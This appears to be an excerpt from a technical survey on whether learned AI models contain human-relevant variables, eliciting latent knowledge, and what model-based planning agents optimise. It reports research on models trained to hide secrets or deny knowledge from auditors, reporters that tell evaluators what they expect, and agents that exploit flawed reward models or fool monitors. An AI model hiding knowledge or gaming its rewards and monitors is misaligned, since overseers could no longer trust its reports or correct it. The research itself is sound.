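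All these tests use situations in which people can say what the right behaviour was. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) discusses a language model that further training makes far more capable than any person. Its original training text contains no examples of such a system, so it has to extrapolate how one would behave, and the result may differ from what people would want on reflection. A user can correct an assistant that misreads an ordinary request, because the user sees the result and knows what they meant, but Demski's believer in ancestral ghosts doesn't yet know what they would want in a world without ghosts, so they could not correct a system that got this wrong.

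## Do learned models contain the variables that people care about?

Wentworth's method for translating between a person's model and an AI system's model works only if the system's model contains something that matches "tree" or "patient". He expects it usually will, because he thinks different learners observing the same world tend to arrive at the same high-level variables. Researchers call this the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it is true, a designer could define utility over the variables of one learned model and expect the next model to contain them too.

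Human language gives the hypothesis some support. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. A parent who points at a dog could mean its tail, its colour or the whole scene, so the baby must have narrowed down the likely meanings before hearing the word. But it is logically possible for learners to make the same predictions using different variables. For example, one program can simulate a patient while another looks up the same readings in a table. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask when a learner can be certain that any other good model determines a given variable in the learner's own model.

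### A variable that every good model determines

Alice and Bob are ideal Bayesian learners who observe two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They give the same probability to every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$, but they may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. Under mediation, $\Lambda$ accounts for everything that the two parts have in common, so they are independent for anyone who knows it:

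$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Under redundancy, each part is enough to work out $\Lambda$ without the other:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two copies of a newspaper, each with its own random smudges. The text is a natural latent because either copy reveals it and the smudges on one copy give no information about those on the other. "The text plus the smudges on the first copy" also mediates, but it isn't a natural latent, because the second copy doesn't reveal those smudges.

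By the main theorem, a natural latent is a function of every latent variable that mediates between the same two parts. For example, if Alice's variable is the text and Bob's is the text together with the editor's name, then Alice's is a function of Bob's. This holds because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given Bob's variable, and Alice's variable can be calculated from either one. Given Bob's variable, Alice's must therefore be independent of itself. Only a constant is independent of itself, so Bob's variable determines Alice's.

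Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if hers is a natural latent. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable, since $X_1$ trivially accounts for whatever it shares with $X_2$, so Alice's variable must be a function of $X_1$ alone. Bob could also use $X_2$, so her variable must be a function of $X_2$ alone as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

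Real variables rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate form. It measures errors in bits of entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and an event with a 90% chance has 0.47. If the mediation condition is off by at most $\varepsilon_{med}$ bits and the redundancy condition by at most $\varepsilon_{red}$, Bob's variable leaves at most $\varepsilon_{med} + 2\varepsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

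In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol tosses a biased coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. Beforehand she considers every bias equally likely. The tosses are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly and $\varepsilon_{med}$ is 0. The majority result is almost redundant, because both batches usually have the same one. Carol can estimate the bias to within about 0.03 from one batch, so the majorities are likely to differ only if the bias is within 0.03 of a half, which has a prior probability of 6%. The exact redundancy error is 0.058 bits. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing. The same limit holds for a physicist who models the coin's shape and weight and never thinks about its bias, provided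 that the tosses are also independent given the shape and weight.

Wentworth and Lorell expect a die's bias to be an approximate natural latent between its first 500 rolls and the next 500, and a gas's temperature to be one between well-separated regions of the gas. They don't calculate the errors in either case.

### What the guarantee requires

Suppose a patient is equally likely to be well or ill, and two instruments each give a wrong reading 10% of the time, independently of each other. The patient's health mediates between the readings, but a single reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, so it is far from redundant. If each instrument instead takes nine independent readings, the readings from either one leave only about 0.005 bits of uncertainty, and the patient's health is very nearly natural.

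If one of the instruments is a faulty monitor that always shows a healthy pulse, its readings carry no information about the patient, and Bob can explain them without a variable for the patient. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a learned model contains variables for hidden facts that leave a trace in only one place, or for people on an island that never sends news.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the two parts, agree on the boundary between them, and each have latent variables that fully explain the connection between the parts. A trained network may violate all three assumptions. The theorem proves that a translation exists but doesn't show how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell say that people would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

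There is an informal argument that learners will tend to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts of the data, so it suits a learner with limited capacity, which can store it and discard the rest. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, so it suits a learner that can't rely on any single input. Experiments are needed to show whether trained networks behave this way.

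### Whether separately trained networks agree

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and improve, even if one learns from images and another from text. They tested this by measuring whether two networks place the same items close together in their internal states, according to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), which itself compares networks with brains.

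One way to measure how similarly two networks represent the same items is to take 1,000 photographs with captions, list each item's ten nearest neighbours in an image network and in a language network, and count the matches. If three of the ten match, the score is 0.3, whereas unrelated lists would score about 0.01. Global measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), instead compare the similarities between all pairs of items.

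In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) checked how much of the agreement between networks could be due to chance. Larger networks can score higher regardless of what they learned, partly because they have more layers from which to pick the best match. The researchers shuffled the pairing between items to estimate the scores expected by chance, then corrected for them. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the tendency of larger models to agree more then largely disappeared from the global measures but remained in the neighbour measures. The networks agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were.

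Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tested dozens of pretrained vision and language models in *From Plato to Aristotle* and thought the correction might have gone too far. They showed that the global trend can vanish because of how the correction handles the best match over many layers, so global convergence remains an open question.

Other results suggest that some of the similarity has little to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Networks with random weights had a CKA of 0.864, while trained ones had 0.612. Shared architecture alone therefore makes networks look alike, and training on the same language lowered their similarity score. The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

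*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) moved internal states between four language models. Words on related topics clustered in three of the four, but synonyms that looked different clustered in only one. We would expect this if the models had mainly learned which words occur together, since "nurse" and "ward" often share a sentence, whereas two names for the same illness may not.

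*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus about what the networks converge to. What they converge to matters more to a designer, because two networks might place the same patients close together just because the patients' notes use similar words, and neither might have a variable for whether a patient is alive. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends judging a representation by its role in what a system does, since similar patterns can arise by chance.

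### A reporter that imitates its teachers

Even if a network tracks the right variable, people still need a way to extract it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor must represent the theft somehow to predict the video correctly, but the video doesn't show it. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a system to report such facts.

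One approach is to add a "reporter" that answers questions using the predictor's internal states, and to train it on easy cases where people know the answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that give the same answers in the easy cases, so this training doesn't favor either one. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor tracks what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and answers "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer, so after a theft clever enough to fool the person, it answers that the diamond is safe. If people mislabel any training cases, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator does, as in Demski's example of the bridge-building classifier.

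Christiano and colleagues suggest that honest answers even to narrow questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, may be enough to define an acceptable utility function for a very powerful system.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on training of this kind. It calls an answer truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches the system's own best guess. For a capable enough system with enough information, the two coincide, so rewarding true answers could train honesty. However, evaluators can reward only what they believe to be true. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty, and every label is right. The system may learn to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's labels. These two approaches give different answers only on code whose faults the engineer would miss.

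According to a theorem by Friedl and colleagues, if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, no method that selects systems only by their training performance is certain to produce an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the system can learn to predict them, any system that performs optimally in every situation must reproduce those mistakes. They add that their results also apply to systems that don't act, such as Bengio's Scientist AI.

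The theorem shows that training may go wrong but does not estimate how often. It also assumes that people and the system share one list of variables, so the problem it describes would remain even if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true.

### Reading facts from internal states

Since the theorem concerns methods that judge only behaviour, researchers have tried to read a model's knowledge from its internal states. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models on questions such as whether a sum is correct. The models answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and made systematic errors when it contained Bob, such as accepting a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

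The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal states as input, on Alice's questions. A probe could have learned to detect either the truth or whatever the model was about to answer. On Bob's questions, the best probe mostly tracked the truth and recovered 89% of the gap between the untruthful and truthful settings. It recovered 75% when trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones.

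| Probe, tested on Bob's hard questions | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Trained with correct labels on Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Two methods without such labels, on the same questions | 54% each |
| The same two methods, trained on all questions | 15% and 36% |

The gap runs from 0.53 to 0.87 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation of true from false scores 1, so closing 75% of it gives a score of about 0.79. The best probe's result also varied by subject. It was 88% for multiplication, 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions. Such errors would matter a great deal to an agent that searched for high-scoring plans, because it could find the cases the probe gets wrong.

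Later work used models that hide one specific fact. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a model that gives hints about a secret word but never says it. While the model gave hints, the secret word "smile" had a high probability in layers 30 to 37. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three families of such models, including one that tailors its advice to the user's gender but denies knowing it. They gave a second AI system, the auditor, information from the models' internal states and asked it to guess the secret. On ordinary requests, this information usually helped the auditor, while the same kind of information from the original model, which had not been trained to keep a secret, generally didn't.

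When the auditor asked about the secret directly, methods that used only the conversation did better, succeeding more than 90% of the time for two of the three families. Reading internal states helped less because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret often doesn't appear in its internal states. An earlier draft reported much stronger results for internal methods. Cywiński and colleagues traced these results to narrow training data, which biased the models' internal states towards the secrets. The advantage shrank when they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. An artificial test can therefore make hidden knowledge look easier to read than it is.

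Instead of planting a secret themselves, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that developers had trained to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts. They asked 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Across ten answers per question, the smaller of their two main models gave 26% of the relevant facts. After further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, the figure rose to 73%. The data for this further training did not contain the facts, so the model must already have known them.

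Probes also detected falsehoods about the censored subjects, although they were trained on other subjects. Their training data paired identical answers, one given to a user who had asked for accurate information and the other to a user who had asked for false information. The probes did about as well as asking the smaller model to judge its own answers, but worse than asking the larger one. No method removed every falsehood, and sparse autoencoders, which split internal states into features that people can label, were not clearly useful. They had helped the auditor in 2025, but here most features only tracked particular words.

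Researchers have also trained language models, called readers here, to answer questions about another model's internal states. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that readers recovered facts the other model had learned in later training, even when its input text didn't mention them. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that training a reader on the internal states it is supposed to audit can make it miss particular concepts. Readers also give false answers, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes one remedy, asking several times and keeping only the answers that recur often enough.

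These experiments give good evidence that models can represent facts that their outputs leave out. However, the researchers already knew every fact they were looking for and could name it in a question. A designer who defined utility over a learned variable would also rely on it in situations that nobody could check.

### State spaces that already contain values

A more basic objection is that no learner first builds a neutral model and then attaches values to it. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that a person's values lie partly in their state space, the way they divide the world into situations and options. She imagines Masha, who grew up following Jewish religious law and is now an atheist. Masha no longer believes the rules matter, but when she plans lunch she still asks, "meat or dairy?" If she had asked "spicy or not?", she might have chosen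 a different lunch.

For a simple artificial agent, Aronowitz accepts that the state space only reflects the goal. The designer can choose the representation $c$ with the highest value

$$VOR(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is the value of the best plan made with $c$, and $C(c)$ is the cost of using it. Suppose a robot has to find its way through a hedge maze. A full three-dimensional map allows a plan worth 10 and costs 4, while a floor plan allows one worth 9 and costs 1. The floor plan is better, by 8 to 6. A robot that trims the hedges needs to know their height, so the floor plan might allow a plan worth only 2, and the full map would win by 6 to 1.

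People's state spaces have other sources as well. In one study that Aronowitz cites, French speakers watching videos tended to mark a new event when a moving person changed direction, while German speakers did not, which matches a difference between the two languages. Such divisions can affect choices. Aronowitz discusses Hamza, who always picks the option that is best for birds but sorts windows into single-glazed and double-glazed when the coating matters much more. On the usual view, he values birds and has a poor model. Aronowitz calls him ambivalent, and thinks he could resolve this by changing his categories or his stated values.

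Her evidence shows that people's categories have many origins, but she knows of no study that tests whether abandoned values survive in them, as in Masha's case. She also restricts the argument to agents with limited computing power. In Jeffrey's decision theory, which Demski recommends, an option's value doesn't depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities. The objection doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI considers every program, but it does apply to any system that has to choose which details to leave out.

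*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) defines states in terms of goals. An experience is a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Two distributions belong to the same "telic" state if the goal ranks them equally. For someone who only wants to reach a park, all routes there form one state. If the person also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass a café form one state and the rest form another.

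An agent learns by changing its policy to bring its likely experiences closer to the state it wants. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024) illustrates an algorithm for this on a simple navigation task with changing goals. Most of the support is still conceptual. Amir and colleagues predict that their agents would learn tasks with rare rewards and long delays faster than ordinary reward-based learners, but do not test this.

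Telic states would not solve the problem that program-based utility was meant to solve. Kosoy's instrumental states separate any two situations that some experiment could distinguish, and telic states merge many of these because the goal ranks them equally. The goal is a ranking of experiences, so a policy that leaves the patient alive and one that lets the patient die fall into the same telic state if they produce the same actions and observations.

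### An experiment that could separate the two views

The natural latents theorem and the goal-based view conflict less than they seem to. The theorem applies only to learners whose variables fully explain how two parts of the world are connected. An agent that keeps only what its goal requires may have no such variables, so the theorem may not apply to it. The dispute is about which of these two kinds of learner results from training.

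Suppose researchers trained several models on the same hospital's records, one to predict every reading, one to schedule staff and one to forecast costs. They could then use cases that doctors had confirmed to train probes that read patients' condition from each model's internal states. They could test the probes on cases where a monitor had failed and the patient's true condition was established later. If the same variable appeared in all the models and stayed accurate when the monitor failed, a designer would have good reason to define utility over it. The evidence would be strongest if a probe also worked on a new model with little or no retraining.

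If the variable appeared only in models whose task required it, the designer would have to choose the training goal with the utility function already in mind. That would undermine the plan to learn a neutral model first, though a model trained to predict everything might still contain what the designer needs. It would be worse if the probe tracked what the doctors had believed at the time. The utility function would then reward fooling the doctors, even if the models shared a variable for the patient.

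Most convergence experiments so far compare networks that process images or text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have largely left open whether models that predict the effects of actions also converge, and an agent needs such a model to plan.

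## What do trained agents that plan in latent states optimise?

Researchers already train agents that plan with a model of what their actions do. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns this model from experience, then searches for good actions, or trains a policy, on futures that the model generates. In many current systems these futures consist of latent states, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from observations, so the agent's objective has to be a function of those numbers. Most designers either fit a predictor to the rewards the agent has received or measure the distance from a predicted state to the encoding of a goal image. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed a cost function that designers would write by hand.

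### Learning from imagined futures

Dreamer is a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019. *Dream to Control* (2019), the paper on the first version, defines the objective as the expected sum of imagined rewards, with later rewards discounted. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its world model has these main parts, where $o_t$ is the observation and $a_t$ the action:

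| Part | What it computes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | $d_t = f(d_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | Carries information forward from earlier steps |
| Encoder | $z_t \sim \mathrm{enc}(d_t, o_t)$ | Compresses the new observation into a short code |
| Dynamics predictor | $\hat z_t \sim \mathrm{dyn}(d_t)$ | Guesses the code without the observation |
| Reward predictor | $\hat r_t \sim \mathrm{rew}(d_t, z_t)$ | Estimates the reward |
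| Decoder | $\hat o_t \sim \mathrm{dec}(d_t, z_t)$ | Reconstructs the observation |

The latent state is the pair $(d_t, z_t)$. Training on recorded experience pushes the model to reconstruct each observation, predict each reward and guess each code in advance. To imagine a future, the model runs without observations. It uses the guess $\hat z_t$ in place of the code, takes an action from the policy, updates its memory and repeats.

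Two more networks learn behaviour from these imagined sequences, which are 16 steps long. An actor chooses actions, and a critic estimates the reward to be expected from each state onwards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the target for a state as

$$R_t = \hat r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}\big]$$

where $v_{t+1}$ is the critic's estimate for the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ sets how much the target relies on the imagined rewards rather than the critic. Suppose the predicted reward is 0, the critic's estimate is 0.5 and the next target is 0.6. With $\gamma = 0.997$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the target is 0.997 × (0.025 + 0.57), or about 0.59. The actor learns to choose actions that lead to high targets.

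DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single set of training settings. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data, a task that requires finding or making 12 items in sequence. During play, DreamerV3 samples actions from its actor without looking ahead. The reward predictor helped train the actor, but it is not used to choose actions during play.

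The DreamerV2 paper, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), explains that the world model stays fixed while the actor and critic learn. The actor therefore can't increase its imagined reward by altering the model, but it can still steer towards states where the model is wrong.

### Objectives fitted to observed rewards

Dreamer's reward predictor scores latent states, which may track things the camera doesn't currently show. This has the same form as Hibbard's model-based utility function, but in Hibbard's proposal the designer describes what matters, whereas Dreamer's predictor learns to reproduce the rewards the agent received.

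Suppose Dreamer controls the medical agent that receives a reward of 1 when a monitor shows a healthy pulse, and its latent state tracks both the patient and the monitor. If the training data include cases where the monitor showed a healthy pulse after the patient had died, the predictor learns to score those cases as highly as recoveries because they also carry a reward of 1, even though the model represents the death. If the monitor was always accurate in training, a predictor that relies on the patient's condition and one that relies on the monitor fit the data equally well, so the rewards don't determine which one the agent learns.

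MuZero, an agent from DeepMind, is a stronger case of the same problem. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it to predict only what its search needs. From its current hidden state, MuZero predicts the reward, the value and the policy for each of the next five steps. Training minimises

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5} \big[\Delta_{reward}(k) + \Delta_{value}(k) + \Delta_{policy}(k)\big] + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

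Here $\Delta_{reward}(k)$ measures the difference between the reward predicted $k$ steps ahead and the reward the agent received. The next two terms compare the predicted value with the return that followed, and the predicted policy with the one that MuZero's search recommended. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. The formula contains no term for reconstructing observations. MuZero matched AlphaZero, which had been given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and its median score on 57 Atari games was about 20 times that of human testers.

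Schrittwieser and colleagues stress that the hidden state need not match the true state of the environment. A patient whose condition never affects the agent's rewards could be missing from the hidden state. A designer who later wanted to define a utility function over that state might find nothing in it that represents the patient.

Dreamer's latent states hold more because they are trained to reconstruct everything visible. In an experiment on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reward and value signals or the reconstruction signal from shaping these states, and found that DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on reconstruction. This favours learning a neutral model before adding goals, at least in games and simulated robots. But reconstruction can also make an agent attend to visually rich details that are irrelevant to its task, as the Zenke Lab (2026) points out in *New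 paper: Dreamer-CDP*, which presents a Dreamer variant without reconstruction.

### Diamonds without practice

DreamerV3 learned by playing, whereas its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without access to the game (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). Dreamer 4 first learned to predict video, then the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks, and finally improved its policy by practising in its world model. It was tested in 1,000 hour-long games.

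| Milestone | Dreamer 4 | A vision-language model trained to imitate the same players |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | Over 90% | Not compared here |
| Iron pickaxe | 29% | 11% |
| Diamond | 0.7% | 0% |

The rewards came from event annotations recorded with the gameplay, so they marked what happened in the game rather than what a player saw. This brings the objective closer to a utility over the world, but it requires a record of the true events, and a hospital, for example, has no such record of everything that matters to its patients.

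Dreamer 4 is also not optimising for the diamond at any given moment. An experienced player needs about 24,000 actions to find one, and at a discount of 0.997 per step, a reward that far away is worth about $5 \times 10^{-32}$ times as much as an immediate one. The agent therefore received a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks as prompts.

Two design choices guard against the model predicting success too often. First, the dynamics are trained only on the half of the clips that were sampled uniformly. The other half shows players completing one of the tasks, so training on it would make the model expect success too often. Second, the model's predictions can't depend on which task the agent has been given. The agent can influence the predicted future only through its actions, so giving it the task of finding a diamond doesn't in itself make a diamond more likely in the model's predictions.

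### Distance to a goal image

A robot can also plan without rewards. The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) that LeCun promotes predicts the encoding of a future observation instead of its pixels. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies this to robot arms. The researchers trained an encoder $E$ on a large collection of videos, froze it, and trained a predictor $P$ on under 62 hours of robot recordings without any reward labels. A person then gives the robot a photograph $x_g$ of the desired result. The robot searches for the actions that minimise

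$$\big\|\,P(a_1..a_T;\, s, z) - E(x_g)\,\big\|_1$$

where $s$ is the position of the robot's hand, $z$ encodes the current camera image, and the bars denote the sum of absolute differences between the two encodings. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again.

The researchers tested this action-conditioned version, V-JEPA 2-AC, in two laboratories absent from its training data, running ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, which learned to imitate demonstrations.

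| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

The last two tasks needed three goal images each, showing the object in the hand, near its destination and in place. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked throughout.

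This objective is a utility over percepts. The encoder processes each image separately, so the formula compares a predicted camera image with the goal photograph. If the robot could hold that photograph in front of its lens, the distance would be close to zero, just as a fake diamond satisfied the agent in Everitt and colleagues' grid. V-JEPA 2-AC probably wouldn't find this trick, because it was trained on recordings of arms moving objects on tables. Its designers would then be relying on its ignorance of the trick, as with an AIXI that never discovers its delusion box.

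The distance also depends on how the encoder scales its features. Suppose an encoding has one number for a cup's position and another for the room's brightness, and the goal is (1, 0). Plan A puts the cup in the right place but casts a shadow, giving (1, 0.6). Plan B leaves the cup short but keeps the light constant, giving (0.6, 0). The distances are 0.6 and 0.4, so the robot chooses B. If retraining halves the scale of the brightness feature, the distances become 0.3 and 0.4, and the robot chooses A. Both encodings carry the same information, so this is a small example of the problem with programs that make the same predictions but receive different utilities.

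*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) deliberately shapes the latent space by training the encoder so that the distance between two states approximates the number of steps needed to get from one to the other. If a goal is one step away through a wall but twelve steps away through the door, the distance should be close to twelve. This improved planning on simple control tasks. The distance measures how far the robot is from the goal, but the goal is still an encoded observation.

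*Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) ties the encoding to the world more directly by adding a training signal that aligns latent states with the physical positions and movements behind the images. The resulting planner succeeded in 100% of trials on a two-room navigation task, 98% on a block-pushing task and 87% on a cube-moving task. A goal expressed in such a latent space depends more on where things are than on how they look, but only for quantities measured during training.

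*RoboJEPA* (2026) instead works out how best to divide a given amount of computing between model size and data for robot world models. Its planner still searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to a goal image, so larger models would improve its predictions without changing what it optimises.

### A cost written by hand

LeCun (2022) published a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, that describes an agent with six modules. One of them, the cost module, measures the agent's "discomfort" as a single number, which the agent tries to keep low. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) describe its two parts, an intrinsic cost that never changes and a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic cost. For a predicted latent state $s$, the total is

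$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)$$

where $IC$ is the intrinsic cost and $TC$ the critic's estimate. The agent imagines several sequences of actions and prefers the one whose predicted states have the lowest total cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that another module, the configurator, can adjust the cost for the task at hand.

This objective is the closest of the three to a utility function over the world, since it would score a predicted state directly, without having to imitate a reward signal. But $IC$ has to refer to something in the state. Battery charge is easy to refer to because a sensor measures it. To include human suffering, designers would have to find it in a learned encoding, which retraining could change. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* also thought that naive choices,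 such as making human pain a cost, could lead a sufficiently advanced system straight to catastrophe.

Later work has adopted the world model more than the intrinsic cost. *VJEPA* (2026) traces planners such as V-JEPA 2-AC back to LeCun's proposal. These planners minimise the distance to a goal image that a person supplies. This avoids having to specify permanent values, but it leaves the agent with no objective beyond reaching the current goal image.

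*AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022), an essay on the blog beren.io, argues that hand-written utility functions will fail for complex goals. An agent whose utility depended on its observations would keep looking at its paperclips, because any it couldn't see would add no utility. A utility function over the agent's internal state avoids this but brings back Hibbard's matching problem. The essay concludes that advanced agents will have to learn their utility functions from examples.

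*Finding Goals in the World Model* proposes learning a utility function over sequences of latent states. It starts from a model in the style of EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, but trains the model only to predict observations. Other programs would then search the model for its human operator, infer the operator's policy, and infer the utility function from that policy. This resembles Hibbard's two-stage design, and it faces Armstrong's objection that behaviour alone doesn't identify a person's values.

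### Planners that find the model's mistakes

Even a good objective can mislead an agent if the model predicts the wrong future. *AGI will have learnt reward models* compares a planner to an adversary of its own reward model, because the planner searches for unusual states that the reward model wrongly scores highly. These states may be easier to reach than real success. Opryshko and colleagues saw this happen in one run of their simulated ant.

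Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect in planners that minimise the distance to a goal image. In their Wall task, an agent must get through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that the model rates best, samples new ones near them, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator after every round, on 148 problems.

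After 11 rounds, 56% of the plans reached the goal. After 30, 39% did, although the model's estimate of the remaining distance kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In every case where the two could be compared, the model rated the failed plan higher.

The cause was partly an error in the data. In the recorded images, the agent moved twice as far per unit of action as the stored positions indicated. The model learned both rates. Its validation error was normal, but it underestimated how far an action moves the agent, so the planner chose actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82%.

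The experiments covered 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved along the way, while the other six lost at most 8%. These losses are also hard to detect from inside the system. On the Wall task, the model's own prediction scored 0.51 at separating failing plans from successful ones, where 0.5 is guessing, and the best of several tests for unusual states scored 0.56.

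*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the phenomenon a definition. Let $J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in the real world and $J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi)$ its expected reward in the model. The model is exploitable if, for some pair of policies,

$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi)$$

For example, a robot might deliver a cup safely 90% of the time if it moves slowly and 60% if it moves fast, while its model predicts 90% and 95%. The paper proves that if the agent can choose among all small variations on some policy, its model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies equally or in their true order. This definition ignores the size of the mistake, so a model that reverses the order of two policies worth 0.900 and 0.901 also counts as exploitable. The paper therefore adds a definition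 that tolerates small losses, and derives a planning horizon within which losses stay small.

### How errors in the model and the reward add up

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate the harm done by a faulty model from the harm done by a faulty reward predictor. Let $\varepsilon_{rew}$ and $\varepsilon_{dyn}$ be the largest errors that the reward predictor and the dynamics model make in any state. For deterministic worlds, the difference between a policy's imagined and real return is at most

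$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big[\varepsilon_{rew} + \frac{\gamma\kappa L_r}{1-\gamma\kappa L_f}\;\varepsilon_{dyn}\Big], \qquad \kappa = 1 + L_\pi$$

The constants $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ limit how much the dynamics, the reward and the policy can change when the state changes slightly. The bound applies only if $\gamma\kappa L_f$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_f = 0.5$ and $L_r = L_\pi = 1$, a reward error of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the bound, while a dynamics error of 0.01 adds 1.8, because each wrong state leads to further wrong states.

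The bound held in all 525 test cases, but the typical gap was about 65 times smaller than the bound. The bound is also of limited use to a designer because it depends on the largest error anywhere, which can't be determined from a trained network's average error on familiar data.

Timor and colleagues also distinguish random errors in the reward from systematic ones. Using more imagined futures cancels the effect on learning of errors that average out to zero. It does not help when the predictor overrates some kinds of behaviour, and the policy then drifts towards that behaviour. The faulty monitor causes systematic errors.

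### Penalties and checks

The most direct remedy for exploitation is to make doubtful futures less attractive. *HaWMPO* (2026), a method for training robot policies inside a video model, estimates how far each imagined segment departs from reality and reduces the reward accordingly:

$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

$H$ is the estimated degree of hallucination and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $H = 0.8$, an apparent success worth 1 counts for 0.6. The penalty works only if the estimate of $H$ is accurate where the planner exploits the model's errors.

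Another approach penalises disagreement between several models. Tian and colleagues compared it with other remedies on the Wall task:

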